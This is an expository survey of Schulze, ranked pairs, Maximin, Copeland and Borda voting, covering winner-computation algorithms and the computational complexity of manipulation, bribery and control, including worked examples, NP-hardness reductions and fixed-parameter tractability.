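# Schulze, ranked pairs and Maximin voting: the complexity of manipulation and control, and fixed-parameter algorithms

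## Elections, ways of interfering with them, and measures of difficulty

Schulze, ranked pairs and Maximin are voting rules for elections in which voters rank the candidates. All three are Condorcet-consistent, meaning that they elect the Condorcet winner, the candidate who beats every other candidate head to head, whenever one exists. Schulze is the most widely used of the three. *Schulze and Ranked-Pairs Voting Are Fixed-Parameter Tractable to Bribe, Manipulate, and Control* (Hemaspaandra, Lavaee and Menton, 2012) lists the Wikimedia Foundation, Debian and the Pirate Party in a dozen countries among Schulze's users. Ranked pairs has similar formal advantages but hardly any users. The three rules are usually compared with two older ones: Copeland, which counts head-to-head victories, and Borda, which awards points by position on the ballot and is not Condorcet-consistent.

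Under any of these rules, voters can misstate their preferences, an organiser can tamper with the list of candidates or voters, and an outsider can buy votes. Each must first work out which false ballot, change to the list or purchase would produce the result they want. This calculation is easy for some rules, but for others no known method is both fast and always correct. Computational social choice, a field between computer science and voting theory, studies how difficult the calculation is for each rule.

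### Rankings, margins and cycles

An election consists of a set of candidates and a list of votes, and each vote is a strict ranking of all the candidates, without ties. (Schulze's rule can also handle ballots with ties, but Maushagen, Niclaus and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Completing the Picture of Control in Schulze and Ranked Pairs Elections*, follow the earlier complexity papers in leaving them out.)

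To get the margin of a over b, we count the voters who prefer a to b and subtract those who prefer b to a. The margin of b over a is the negative of this. If x of the n voters prefer a, the margin is x − (n − x) = 2x − n, so the margins in an election are all even or all odd, like n. The weighted majority graph has one node per candidate and an arrow from each candidate to every other, and the weight on the arrow from a to b is the margin of a over b. The winners under Schulze, ranked pairs, Maximin, Copeland and Borda depend only on this graph, so two elections with the same margins have the same winners under each of these rules, even if the ballots differ.

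An election may have no Condorcet winner. Menton and Singh (2012), in *Manipulation and Control Complexity of Schulze Voting*, give an example with eight voters, in which three rank a > b > c, three rank b > c > a, and two rank c > a > b. The voters prefer a to b by five to three (a margin of 2), b to c by six to two (a margin of 4), and c to a by five to three (a margin of 2), so each candidate loses to another. Such a majority cycle is called Condorcet's paradox. Condorcet-consistent rules differ only in what they do when there is no Condorcet winner.

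Someone who wants to prove a theorem about these rules would like to choose the margins freely and not worry about ballots. A construction that McGarvey published in 1953 allows this. Take two candidates a and b, call the others c₁ to c₉ (or however many there are), and add two votes:

- a > b > c₁ > c₂ > … > c₉
- c₉ > … > c₂ > c₁ > a > b

Two votes that both place a above b but disagree on every other pair of candidates raise the margin of a over b by 2 and leave the other margins unchanged. Starting with no votes, where all margins are 0, we can add such vote pairs for each pair of candidates until its margin is right. Any graph whose weights are all even is therefore the weighted majority graph of some election, as long as the two arrows between each pair of candidates carry opposite weights. If the weights are all odd, we first add one arbitrary vote, which makes every margin 1 or −1,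 and then adjust the margins in steps of 2 as before.

The cycle above needs one vote pair for a over b, two for b over c and one for c over a. These eight votes are exactly the ballots in Menton and Singh's example.

The number of votes equals the sum of the positive margins, so it stays manageable when the margins are 2 or 4. Very large margins require very many votes unless votes can be weighted, in which case two votes of weight w replace w pairs of unweighted votes. McGarvey's own theorem was only about which candidates beat which. According to *What Majority Decisions Are Possible*, the original proof used m(m − 1) voters for m candidates, two for each pair of candidates, and Stearns later reduced this to m.

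### The attack problems

Each kind of interference is posed as a yes/no problem. Given an election, a distinguished candidate p and usually a budget k, can the attacker reach the goal within the rules of the attack? The goal is to make p win in the constructive form and to stop p from winning in the destructive form. Menton and Singh, like Hemaspaandra and colleagues, match most of the control problems with familiar practices.

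| Attack | What the attacker may do | Familiar counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | A coalition of known size casts any rankings it likes | Strategic voting |
| Bribery | An outsider rewrites at most k votes | Vote buying |
| Control by adding voters | The chair admits at most k voters from a given pool | Get-out-the-vote drive |
| Control by deleting voters | The chair removes at most k voters | Voter suppression |
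| Control by adding candidates | The chair admits at most k candidates from a pool, or any number in the unlimited version | Spoiler candidates |
| Control by deleting candidates | The chair removes at most k candidates | Restrictive ballot access |
| Control by replacing voters or candidates | The chair removes at most k and admits equally many from a pool | Elections of fixed size |
| Control by partition | The chair splits the voters or candidates and holds a first round | Gerrymandering, primaries |

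The chair is the organiser of the election. When the chair adds candidates, the votes already rank everyone in the pool, and the chair only decides which candidates count. In destructive control by deleting candidates, the chair may not delete p, because that would make the problem trivial. Eleven versions of control have become standard benchmarks: adding voters, deleting voters, adding candidates, deleting candidates, adding candidates without limit, and three kinds of partition, each with two ways of handling first-round ties. Each version has a constructive and a destructive form, which gives the 22 cases that papers in this field often count. Control by replacement was introduced later and is not among them.

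Papers use different conventions for whether a candidate who ties for first has won. In the nonunique-winner model p only has to be among the winners, while in the unique-winner model p must be the only winner. Schulze's rule elects both a and b in the eight-voter cycle, so a chair who wants a to win has already succeeded in the nonunique-winner model but still has to act in the unique-winner model. A chair who wants a to lose has already succeeded in the unique-winner model, because a tie counts as a loss for a, but still has to act in the nonunique-winner model. The two models coincide for a rule that always elects exactly one candidate, such as ranked pairs with a fixed way to break ties.

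If a voting rule always elects somebody, a briber can stop p from being the sole winner exactly when the briber can make some other candidate at least a joint winner. A fast algorithm for constructive bribery in the nonunique-winner model therefore also solves destructive bribery in the unique-winner model when run once for each rival of p. No comparable method works in the other direction, and destructive problems are often easier.

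All these problems also assume that the attacker knows every vote. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2005) observe in *Anyone but Him* that full information is a special case of any natural model with partial information, so a proof that an attack is hard carries over to those models, though a proof that it is easy does not.

### Where the questions came from, and who else asks them

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, implies that under any non-dictatorial rule that picks a single winner from three or more possible ones, a voter can sometimes benefit from an insincere ballot. In *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) suggested that computational difficulty could protect against this, because finding the right insincere ballot might take too long. Their example was Copeland voting with a tie-break from chess tournaments,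 which adds up the scores of the opponents each tied candidate defeated. Its winner is easy to compute, but they proved that a single voter's manipulation problem is NP-complete. In 1992 they studied how hard it is for an election's chair to make a chosen candidate win, using seven types of constructive control. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe introduced destructive control, in which the chair tries to stop a particular candidate from winning, in a 2005 conference paper and a 2007 journal article. They found that a voting system can be safe against constructive control but still vulnerable to destructive control.

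These questions also matter to people who are not attackers. A campaign that wants to know whether a voter drive could still change the result faces the problem of control by adding voters. Maushagen and colleagues mention the operator of a computer cluster who has to decide whether to start new nodes. Perhaps the most important case is that of auditors, who want to know an election's margin of victory. This is the smallest number of votes whose change would change the outcome, and it differs from the margin between two candidates. Xia points out in *Computing the Margin of Victory for Various Voting Rules* that, for a rule with a single winner, deciding whether this number is at most k is the same problem as destructive bribery with budget k.

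Risk-limiting audits, which compare a random sample of electronic records with the paper ballots, need fewer ballots when the margin of victory is large. *Risk-Limiting Audits for Condorcet Elections* (Blom, Stuckey and colleagues, 2023) extends such audits to several Condorcet rules, including ranked pairs. Computational hardness is welcome as protection against bribery, but it also makes the margin harder for auditors to compute. Bounds can help when the exact margin is unavailable. *STV Audit Graphs* (2026) places the margin between 11,500 and 16,021 ballots for one election under the single transferable vote, a rule that eliminates candidates round by round.

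### P, NP and reductions

An algorithm is efficient here if its number of steps is at most a polynomial in the size of the input. P is the class of yes/no problems that have such an algorithm. NP is the class of yes/no problems for which every "yes" answer has evidence that can be checked in polynomial time. The attack problems are in NP for every rule whose winners can be computed efficiently, because the attack itself is the evidence. To check it, we change the k votes, run the rule and see who wins.

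A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as difficult as every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Hardness is proved by a reduction, a fast translation that turns each instance of a known hard problem into an instance of the new one with the same answer. Menton and Singh reduce from 3SAT, which asks whether a logical formula whose clauses contain three terms each can be satisfied by setting its variables to true or false. From the formula they build a Schulze election with a candidate for each clause, some auxiliary candidates, and two candidates for each variable, "true" and "false", whom the chair may add. The margins they list are all 2 or 4, so McGarvey's construction produces the ballots quickly. The chair can make p a winner by adding candidates exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. A fast algorithm for the chair's problem would therefore give fast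 algorithms for 3SAT and every other problem in NP.

Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, meaning that P and NP are different. *How Hard Is It to Impact the Impact of Your Paper?* (2026) still treats this as an assumption, and calling a problem "hard" always depends on it.

### When one number is small

NP-hardness lumps the whole input together, although real elections are lopsided. A national election has a handful of candidates and millions of voters. A hiring committee, as Chen, Faliszewski and colleagues (2014), in *Elections with Few Voters*, point out, may have a few members and hundreds of applicants. Parameterized complexity singles out one such number, the parameter k, and asks whether the difficulty is confined to it. (The number of candidates, the number of voters and the attacker's budget can each play this part.)

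A problem is fixed-parameter tractable, or FPT, if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) times a polynomial in the input size, where f is any computable function and the degree of the polynomial does not depend on k. If the degree may grow with k, the problem is in the larger class XP. Both kinds of algorithm run in polynomial time for each fixed k, but their running times can differ enormously, as an example in *Parameterized Algorithms* (Cygan, Fomin and colleagues, 2016) shows. A doorman has a list of n = 1,000 guests, knows which pairs would fight, and may turn away at most k = 10 people to prevent fights. Trying every group of ten takes about 2.6 · 10²³ attempts, and the running time of this method grows like nᵏ. A faster method picks a pair who would fight and branches on which of the two to turn away. Each branch stops after at most ten rejections, so the method takes roughly 2ᵏ ·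 k · n steps, or about ten million. At a billion steps a second, the first method would take some eight million years and the second about a hundredth of a second.

The same gap appears in elections. With j candidates there are j! possible rankings, or vote types, and a coalition of n voters only has to decide how many of its members cast each type. The number of ways to do so grows like n to the power j! − 1, an exponent of 5 for three candidates, 23 for four and 119 for five. Trying them all is an XP algorithm, but it is already impractical for a hundred voters and four candidates. Hemaspaandra and colleagues remark that brute force often places voting problems in XP, so they aimed for the stricter standard of FPT.

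W[1]-hardness and W[2]-hardness are evidence that a problem is not fixed-parameter tractable, much as NP-hardness is evidence that a problem has no polynomial-time algorithm. The classes are ordered FPT ⊆ W[1] ⊆ W[2] ⊆ … ⊆ XP. A problem is W[1]-hard if every problem in W[1] reduces to it by a translation that runs in FPT time and keeps the new parameter bounded by a function of the old one. W[2]-hardness is defined in the same way, with W[2] in place of W[1]. A typical W[1]-hard problem is to find k people in a network who all know one another, and a typical W[2]-hard one is to choose k sets that together cover a given collection of items. Neither has an FPT algorithm unless FPT = W[1], but both are in XP, since one can try every group of k people or k sets.

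A problem is harder still if it remains NP-hard when the parameter is a fixed constant. Such a problem is called para-NP-hard, and it has no XP algorithm either unless P = NP. An example is colouring a graph with k colours so that neighbours always get different colours, with k as the parameter, because this is NP-complete for k = 5.

### Immune, vulnerable, resistant

A voting rule is called immune to an attack if the attack can never succeed. For example, the bare Condorcet system, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise nobody, is immune to constructive control by adding candidates. A candidate who loses a head-to-head contest still loses it after new candidates enter, so adding candidates can never turn a loser into the winner. Schulze and ranked pairs are both immune to control by cloning, which means adding near-copies of a candidate. Immunity is rare. If an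 attack sometimes succeeds, the rule is called vulnerable to it when the attack problem is in P and resistant when the problem is NP-hard.

Resistance concerns the worst case. If P and NP differ, it means that no polynomial-time algorithm answers correctly for every election, but a simple program may still answer correctly for nearly all of them. In *A Complexity-of-Strategic-Behavior Comparison between Schulze's Rule and Ranked Pairs*, Parkes and Xia recommend ranked pairs partly for its resistance, but concede that NP-hardness is "merely a worst-case concept". Resistance is also compatible with fixed-parameter tractability. Under both Schulze and ranked pairs, bribery is NP-hard when the number of candidates is unlimited, but FPT when that number is the parameter.

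## Computing the winner under each rule

Every attack problem builds on computing a winner, which can start from the margins under all five rules. With n voters and m candidates, computing the margins takes about n · m² steps, because each pair of candidates is compared on each ballot.

### Five procedures and one election

Parkes and Xia give a small election on which the rules disagree. It has four candidates and these margins:

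- b over c: 8
- c over d: 8
- a over d: 6
- d over b: 6
- a over c: 4
- b over a: 2

McGarvey's construction turns the margins into 34 ballots. Everyone loses to somebody, so there is no Condorcet winner.

Borda gives a candidate m − 1 points for each first place, m − 2 for each second place, and so on down to 0 for last place. A candidate therefore earns one point each time a voter ranks them above a rival, which comes to (n + margin)/2 points against each rival. Copeland gives one point for every rival a candidate beats head to head and α points for every tie, for a fixed α between 0 and 1. No two candidates tie here, so α makes no difference. Maximin, also known as minimax or the Simpson–Kramer rule, elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head margin is highest.

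| Candidate | Margins against the others | Maximin | Copeland | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | −2 (b), 4 (c), 6 (d) | −2 | 2 | 55 |
| b | 2 (a), 8 (c), −6 (d) | −6 | 2 | 53 |
| c | −4 (a), −8 (b), 8 (d) | −8 | 1 | 49 |
| d | −6 (a), 6 (b), −8 (c) | −8 | 1 | 47 |

Maximin and Borda elect a, while Copeland leaves a and b tied.

Schulze's rule takes chains of victories into account as well as direct contests. The strength of a path from x to y is the smallest margin along it, and S(x, y) is the strength of the strongest such path. Candidate x is a winner if S(x, y) ≥ S(y, x) for every rival y. In the example the strongest paths have these strengths:

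| From | to a | to b | to c | to d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| b | 2 | – | 8 | 8 |
| c | 2 | 6 | – | 8 |
| d | 2 | 6 | 6 | – |

Candidate a loses to b directly, but the path a → d → b has strength 6, and no path to a is stronger than 2. Schulze's rule therefore elects a.

Ranked pairs, which Tideman proposed in 1987, goes through the pairs of candidates from the largest margin to the smallest and locks in each victory unless it would close a cycle with earlier ones. The locked-in victories form a ranking, and the candidate at the top wins. Here the rule locks in b over c, c over d and a over d. It skips d over b, because b over c and c over d already place b above d. Then it locks in a over c and b over a. The ranking is b > a > c > d regardless of the order in which the rule takes pairs with equal margins, so b wins.

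The two rules treat d's victory over b differently. Ranked pairs discards it because it is the weakest link in the cycle b → c → d → b, which leaves a with no path to b. Schulze's rule discards no victories, so a's path to b can still use this link.

Döring, Brill and Heitzig (2025), in *The River Method*, call a candidate immune if, for every defeat the candidate suffers, a path at least as strong as the defeat leads back to the victor. Both winners here are immune. Candidate a loses to b by 2 but has a path to b of strength 6, and b loses to d by 6 but has the path b → c → d, of strength 8. Candidates c and d are not immune, because each suffers a defeat by 8 and has no path back that strong. Schulze and ranked pairs elect only immune candidates, so here they differ over which of the two to elect.

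### What separates the rules

Maximin offers no such guarantee. Suppose that a, b and c form a cycle with margins of 10 and that each of them beats d by 2. Thirty voters can produce these margins if ten rank a > b > c, ten rank b > c > a and ten rank c > a > b, while sixteen of the thirty put d last and fourteen put d first. The worst margin is −10 for each of a, b and c but −2 for d, so Maximin elects d, who loses every contest. Schulze, Copeland and Borda all leave a, b and c tied, and ranked pairs elects one of them, depending on how it breaks ties.

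The same thirty ballots show two more weaknesses of Maximin. No voter ranks d between any two of a, b and c, so these three are clones in Tideman's sense. If b and c withdraw, a beats d by 16 votes to 14 and wins, so their side loses the original election because it runs three similar candidates instead of one. If every ballot is reversed, d beats everyone and Maximin elects d again, which means the rule picks the same candidate as best and as worst. This violates reversal symmetry, which requires that a candidate who is the only winner must not win when all voters reverse their rankings.

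*The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) presents the rule as a slight modification of Maximin that meets these objections. In simulations of random elections that Wright ran in 2009, the two rules agreed in almost 99% of cases.

A rule is independent of clones if adding or removing a clone never changes whether one of the clones wins or whether any other candidate wins. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, report that Tideman once won a grade-school election after nominating his opponent's best friend. Under Borda, a side can instead gain by nominating a clone of its own candidate. If three voters prefer a to b and two prefer b to a, then a wins. If a candidate b′ is added and everyone ranks b′ directly below b, then b wins by 7 points to 6. Copeland fails more mildly. In a three-way cycle a → b → c → a, all three candidates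 tie. If a is split into two clones, the stronger clone and c have two victories each, and b drops out of the tie.

| Property | Schulze | Ranked pairs | Maximin | Copeland | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always elects a Condorcet winner | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Never elects a candidate who loses every contest | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Monotonicity | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
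| Independence of clones | yes | with suitable tie-breaking | no | no | no |
| Reversal symmetry | yes | yes, apart from ties | no | only if α = ½ | yes |
| Ties become rare as voters increase | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

The five rules do not differ on monotonicity, which means that a winner still wins after some voters move them up and change nothing else. Copeland's entry for reversal symmetry depends on α because reversing the ballots exchanges victories and defeats. With α = ½, this reverses the order of the scores. With a larger α, a candidate who ties with everyone can outscore three rivals who form a cycle, both before and after the reversal. Copeland also produces ties that persist however many voters there are. In the 34-voter election, a and b would still tie if each ballot were replaced by a thousand copies and a few voters then changed their ballots.

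Schulze and ranked pairs are almost indistinguishable on these properties, but they differ on finer ones. Independence of clones leaves open which clone wins. Berker and colleagues study a stricter condition, composition consistency, under which the rule must also choose the right candidate from the winning group. Most clone-independent rules fail it, though one variant of ranked pairs passes. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) examines whether participants can recognise a rule's protection against clones from the way it proceeds, round by round. It finds that ranked pairs meets this condition and Schulze does not, because Schulze's procedure has no natural rounds. Döring and colleagues point out that under both rules a new candidate can change the outcome even if every voter ranks the newcomer below some candidate already running.

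### Faster algorithms for Schulze

Borda, Copeland and Maximin need only one pass over the m² margins. Schulze's rule takes more work, since the number of paths grows exponentially with m. The usual method is the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which starts with S(x, y) equal to the margin of x over y and then admits the candidates one at a time as intermediate stops. When it admits k, it replaces every S(x, y) by

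max( S(x, y), min( S(x, k), S(k, y) ) ).

The update keeps the old path unless the detour through k is stronger. In the 34-voter election, admitting d raises S(a, b) from −2 to 6. The method admits m candidates and updates about m² entries each time, so it takes about m³ steps, which is trivial for ten candidates but slow for ten thousand.

Sornat, Vassilevska Williams and Xu (2021), in *Fine-Grained Complexity and Algorithms for the Schulze Voting Method*, studied how much of this computation is necessary. Checking whether a given candidate wins takes about m² steps, because it requires only the strongest paths to and from that candidate. The best earlier algorithm for finding all winners took about m^2.69 steps and relied on matrix multiplication techniques that can be impractical. The paper's algorithm for this task takes an expected m² log⁴ m steps, up to a constant factor. It removes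 arrows from weakest to strongest and tracks which candidates can still reach one another. Any algorithm has to read about m² margins, so little further improvement is possible.

The bottleneck is then the earlier step of computing the margins from the ballots. Sornat and colleagues prove that, when there are about as many voters as candidates, this step is as hard as Dominance Product, the problem of counting, for two square matrices A and B and each pair i and j, how many k satisfy A[i, k] ≤ B[k, j]. If A[i, k] and B[k, j] are the positions of candidates i and j on ballot k, this count is the number of voters who rank i above j. When they wrote, nobody had improved on an exponent of 2.5 for Dominance Product in thirty years. They also show that avoiding the margins would not help much, because even testing whether a single candidate wins directly from the ballots in clearly less than m^2.5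 steps would give a breakthrough on a closely related matrix problem.

*Fast Schulze Voting Using Quickselect* (Arora, Eppstein and Huynh, 2024) gives a simpler method. It picks a random candidate p, computes the strongest paths from p to everyone and from everyone to p, and keeps only the candidates who beat p in Schulze's sense. It repeats this with the remaining candidates until nobody beats the candidate it picked, who is then a winner. Each round takes about m² steps, and the expected number of rounds is proportional to log m, so the expected total is proportional to m² log m. One more round tests whether the winner is unique. The method does not list all tied winners, so the 2021 algorithm still has the better bound for that task.

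The path computations must still use the whole graph, including candidates who have already been eliminated. In the 34-voter election, if the algorithm picks c first, only a and b remain. If it then compared just these two, it would wrongly elect b, who beats a by 2 head-to-head. In the whole graph, a beats b through a path that includes d, who has already been eliminated.

*A New Method for Finding the Schulze Winner Set* (Goto, Nakada and Fujishige, June 2026) describes the rule as a process of elimination that deletes the weakest arrows first. As soon as one group of candidates can no longer reach another group that can still reach it, the procedure drops the first group. It continues until no arrows remain, and the paper proves that the remaining candidates are exactly the Schulze winners. In the 34-voter election, the procedure ends once it deletes b's victory over a by 2, because then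 nobody can reach a. A straightforward implementation takes about m³ log m steps, and a sophisticated data structure lowers the exponent to roughly 2⅔. Neither bound beats the earlier algorithms, so the paper mainly contributes a simpler account of Schulze's rule. That account also yields a proof that removing a candidate who loses every contest never changes the Schulze winners.

### Large elections and parallel computers

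With a fixed order for breaking ties, ranked pairs also runs in polynomial time. A program sorts the pairs and, before locking in each victory, checks whether it would complete a cycle with those already locked in. Keeping a table of which candidates already stand above which others limits the total to about m³ steps.

Schulze and ranked pairs differ in how well the work divides among many processors. *Computing the Schulze Method for Large-Scale Preference Data Sets* (Csar, Lackner and Pichler, 2018) shows that deciding whether a candidate wins is NL-complete for Schulze and P-complete for ranked pairs. Problems in NL can be solved with very little memory by a machine that may guess, and they suit parallel computation. For Schulze, the machine guesses a path one candidate at a time and stores only the current candidate and how strong the path must be. P-complete problems are the hardest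 in P, and researchers believe that parallel processors cannot speed them up dramatically. The obstacle in ranked pairs is that each decision to lock in a victory depends on all the decisions before it.

Fitzsimmons, Hassan and Hemaspaandra found that the original proof for ranked pairs was wrong and supplied a correct one, which the updated paper includes. The new proof starts from a P-complete problem in which arrows are added to a graph in a given order, skipping any that would close a cycle, and the question is whether a particular arrow from u to v is added. The proof inserts a new candidate z between u and v. The victory of z over v comes first in the order, and the victory of u over z takes the old arrow's place. Ranked pairs then skips u's victory over z exactly when the original process skips the arrow. In that case nobody ends up above z, and a suitable tie-breaking order makes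 z the winner.

For Schulze, Csar and colleagues tested a parallel program on Spotify's 2017 music charts, treating each country's daily chart as one ballot. The largest data set had 18,407 songs and 15,553 ballots. Four machines with eight cores each found the winners of every data set in under six and a half minutes. On a single core, the largest took 105 minutes, whereas the researchers stopped a Floyd–Warshall program after five hours. Floyd–Warshall computes a full ranking, so the comparison somewhat favors the new program. Much of the speed came from a quick test that rules out any candidate whose worst defeat is larger than their best victory. At most twelve songs in each data set remained after this test.

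### Ties in ranked pairs

Ranked pairs is not fully defined without a rule for handling equal margins. In the earlier eight-voter cycle, b beats c by 4, a beats b by 2 and c beats a by 2. The rule first locks in b over c. If it then locks in a over b, a wins, but if it locks in c over a, b wins. Hemaspaandra and colleagues therefore require a complete definition to include two tie-breaking functions, one for the order of pairs with equal margins and one for the direction of a pair whose margin is zero.

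A fixed tie order is convenient, but it makes the rule non-neutral, meaning that the rule no longer treats all candidates equally. With two candidates and two voters who disagree, the tie order alone decides, and it favours the same candidate every time. Tideman's original version avoided this by declaring every candidate who comes first under at least one tie order a winner. The full list of winners can also prove that a victory did not depend on an arbitrary tie-break, as *Practical Algorithms for STV and Ranked Pairs with Parallel Universes Tiebreaking* (2018) points out.

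In the fairer version of ranked pairs, a candidate wins if some tie order puts them first. Brill and Fischer, in *The Price of Neutrality for the Ranked Pairs Method*, prove that deciding whether a given candidate wins under this version is NP-complete. The difficulty is that exponentially many tie orders might put that candidate first. Finding one winner is easy, since any tie order produces one, and so is checking whether a complete ranking can result from some tie order.

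Their proof makes the tie order choose truth values for a logical formula. For each variable there are four candidates, T, F, T′ and F′, in a cycle:

- T beats F′ by 4
- F′ beats F by 2
- F beats T′ by 4
- T′ beats T by 2

Ranked pairs locks in both margins of 4 and can then lock in only one of the margins of 2. Locking in T′ over T makes the variable true, and locking in F′ over F makes it false. Each clause of the formula has a candidate y, who beats a distinguished candidate d by 2 and loses by 2 to the T or F of every literal in the clause. Candidate d beats every T′ and F′ by 2. For d to win, a path such as d → T′ → T → y must block each y's victory over d. Such a path exists for every clause exactly when the chosen truth values satisfy the formula.

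*k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (2017) shows that the problem remains NP-complete with as few as eight voters. This hardness matters less in large elections, because Brill and Fischer expect few equal margins when voters far outnumber candidates, which would leave few orders to try.

If a chairperson's ballot determines the tie order in advance, the rule is neutral and fast to compute, but it no longer treats all voters alike. Drawing the chairperson at random restores equal treatment in a probabilistic sense. If the chairperson instead picks a favourite from the full list of winners, computing the winner is hard again, because it requires computing that list first. Zavist and Tideman also showed in 1989 that ranked pairs is independent of clones only with a particular kind of tie-breaking, and they built theirs from the ballot of one designated voter.

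Complexity results about attacks on ranked pairs therefore depend on how the rule handles ties. With a fixed tie order, a program can quickly check whether a proposed attack works. If a candidate wins whenever at least one tie order elects it, manipulation is NP-complete even for a coalition with no members, because the problem is then to decide whether the candidate already wins.

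## Deciding whether a coalition of voters can change the winner

A coalition of M voters, called the manipulators, has not yet voted. They want a distinguished candidate p to win or, in the destructive version, to lose. Every vote counts once here, and ranked pairs breaks ties using a fixed order.

### Changing the 34-voter election

In the 34-voter election, b beats c by 8, c beats d by 8, a beats d by 6, d beats b by 6, a beats c by 4 and b beats a by 2. Suppose some supporters of b arrive late and want b to be the only winner. Each extra vote moves every margin up or down by 1.

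Under Borda, a leads b by 55 points to 53. One more vote with b first and a last puts b ahead, 56 to 55.

Under Maximin, b's worst margin is −6, against d, and a's is −2, against b. Each vote that ranks b first raises b's worst margin by 1 and lowers a's by 1. Two such votes produce a tie at −4, and three put b ahead, −3 to −5. Schulze's rule requires the same number of votes. The strongest path from a to b has strength 6, and the strongest path from b to a has strength 2. Each vote that ranks b first weakens every arrow into b by 1 and strengthens the arrow from b to a by 1, so both strengths are 4 after two votes, and b leads 5 to 3 after three.

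Under Copeland, a and b tie with two victories each. Giving b a third victory would take more than six votes, since d beats b by 6. Taking a victory away from a requires fewer. Four votes b > c > a > d turn a's victory over c into a tie, which leaves a and c with 1 + α points each, so b wins alone if α is below 1. If α = 1, the supporters need six votes, enough to turn b's defeat by d into a tie.

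Ranked pairs already elects b, so here a's supporters are the ones who need to manipulate. Two votes a > c > d > b raise d's victory over b from 6 to 8 and lower b's victory over c from 8 to 6. The rule now locks in c over d and d over b, skips b over c because it would close a cycle, and ends with the ranking a > c > d > b. The decisive change is that the rule now considers d over b before b over c, although neither contest involves a. A single vote of this kind leaves both victories at 7, so it works only if tie-breaking puts d over b before b over c.

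### One manipulator under Borda, Copeland and Maximin

For a single voter, a greedy method described by Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick in 1989 solves the problem under all three rules that give candidates scores. The voter ranks p first, then fills each place from the top down with any remaining candidate whose score would stay below p's if ranked there. If no remaining candidate qualifies for a place, no ballot makes p the sole winner.

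The greedy method never has to undo a choice. The manipulator's ballot affects a candidate's score under these rules only through which candidates it ranks above that candidate, and adding candidates above never raises the score. If a successful ballot V exists and the greedy method has filled some places, the next place can go to x, the highest candidate in V not yet placed. Everyone above x in V already has a place, so x scores no higher in the next place than in V.

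As an example for Maximin, suppose f beats g by 6, g beats e by 6, e beats p by 6, p beats f by 8, and all other pairs tie. Adding one vote that ranks p first raises p's worst margin from −6 to −5. Candidate f can take any position below p. Candidate g must be ranked below f, since otherwise g's worst margin would also rise to −5, and e must be ranked below g for the same reason. The ballot p > f > g > e makes p the sole winner.

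If instead e beats f by 6 and p ties with f, e, f and g form a cycle. A single manipulator fails because whichever rival they rank second draws level with p. Two manipulators succeed by voting p > f > g > e and p > g > e > f, which break the cycle at different points. Each rival's worst margin is then −6 or lower, while p's rises to −4.

Destructive manipulation, in which a coalition tries to stop a candidate p from winning, stays easy under these three rules whatever the coalition's size. For each rival x, the algorithm checks whether p loses when all manipulators rank x first and p last. No other ballots could raise x's score or lower p's any further, so the coalition can stop p only if p loses in at least one of these checks.

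### Coalitions under Maximin

Maximin is computationally hard for a coalition to manipulate because cycles can be cut in different places. In *Complexity of Unweighted Coalitional Manipulation Under Some Common Voting Rules*, Xia, Zuckerman and colleagues (2009) proved that the problem is NP-complete for any fixed number of manipulators that is two or more.

Their reduction starts from a routing problem. A directed graph contains four special nodes u, u′, v and v′, and the question is whether it has a path from u to u′ and a path from v to v′ that share no node. This problem is NP-complete. The election has a candidate for each node, plus p, and for two manipulators the margins are as follows:

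- every other candidate beats p by 8
- for each arrow from s to t in the graph, s beats t by 6
- v′ beats u by 8, and u′ beats v by 8
- all remaining pairs tie

Both manipulators rank p first, so p's worst margin ends at −6, and every rival's worst margin must end lower. For t's defeat by s to bring t below −6, both manipulators must rank s above t, which moves that margin from −6 to −8. The defeats of u by v′ and of v by u′ start out larger, so it is enough for one manipulator to rank v′ above u and for one to rank u′ above v.

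From any rival, we can step to an opponent whose victory keeps that rival below p, then repeat from that opponent. Because there are finitely many candidates, the steps eventually form a cycle. A ranking cannot contain a cycle, so neither manipulator agrees with every step. The cycle must therefore include both the step from u to v′ and the step from v to u′, with one manipulator supporting each. Read backwards, the rest of the cycle forms a path from u to u′ and a path from v to v′ that share no node. Conversely, if two such paths exist, one manipulator ranks the u-path above the v-path and the other does the reverse.

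The minimum number of manipulators that p needs is much easier to approximate than to find exactly. Here, a candidate's Maximin score is the smallest number of voters who prefer that candidate to any one rival, so each vote with p first adds 1 to p's score. If p trails the highest-scoring rival by g points, at least g + 1 manipulators are necessary. Zuckerman, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2009), in *Algorithms for the coalitional manipulation problem*, gave a greedy algorithm that needs at most twice the minimum number.

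*An Algorithm for the Coalitional Manipulation Problem under Maximin* (Zuckerman, Lev and Rosenschein, 2011) improved on it. For each ballot, the algorithm draws an arrow from every rival to the opponents responsible for that rival's current score. Once one of these opponents is on the ballot, the rival can be placed below it without gaining a point. The algorithm places these rivals first, starting with those with the lowest scores. When none remain, it tries to break a cycle next to a candidate with a low score. As a result, the best rival's score rises at most once in every two ballots. After 2(g + 1) ballots, p has gained 2g + 2 points and the best rival at most g + 1, so p leads.

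If no two candidates have edges to each other in these graphs, the best rival gains at most one point in every three ballots. The coalition is then at most 5/3 of the minimum size, and the ratio approaches 3/2 in large elections. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio below 3/2 unless P = NP. When two manipulators suffice, such an algorithm would have to return fewer than three, so it would solve the two-manipulator problem, which is NP-complete.

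### Coalitions under Borda and Copeland

Under Borda, the manipulators all rank their preferred candidate p first, after which each rival can take only a certain number of further points before catching up with p. Each manipulator's ballot gives each of the m − 1 rivals a different score from 0, 1, 2, … , m − 2. A single manipulator can give the highest scores to the rivals that can take the most points. Two manipulators have to coordinate their scores so that every rival's total stays within its limit, and deciding whether they can do so is NP-complete. *Complexity of and Algorithms for the Manipulation of Borda, Nanson's and Baldwin's Voting Rules* (Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues, 2014) presents a proof, and *New Approximations for Coalitional Manipulation in Scoring Rules* also credits Betzler, Niedermeier and Woeginger, who published a proof in 2011.

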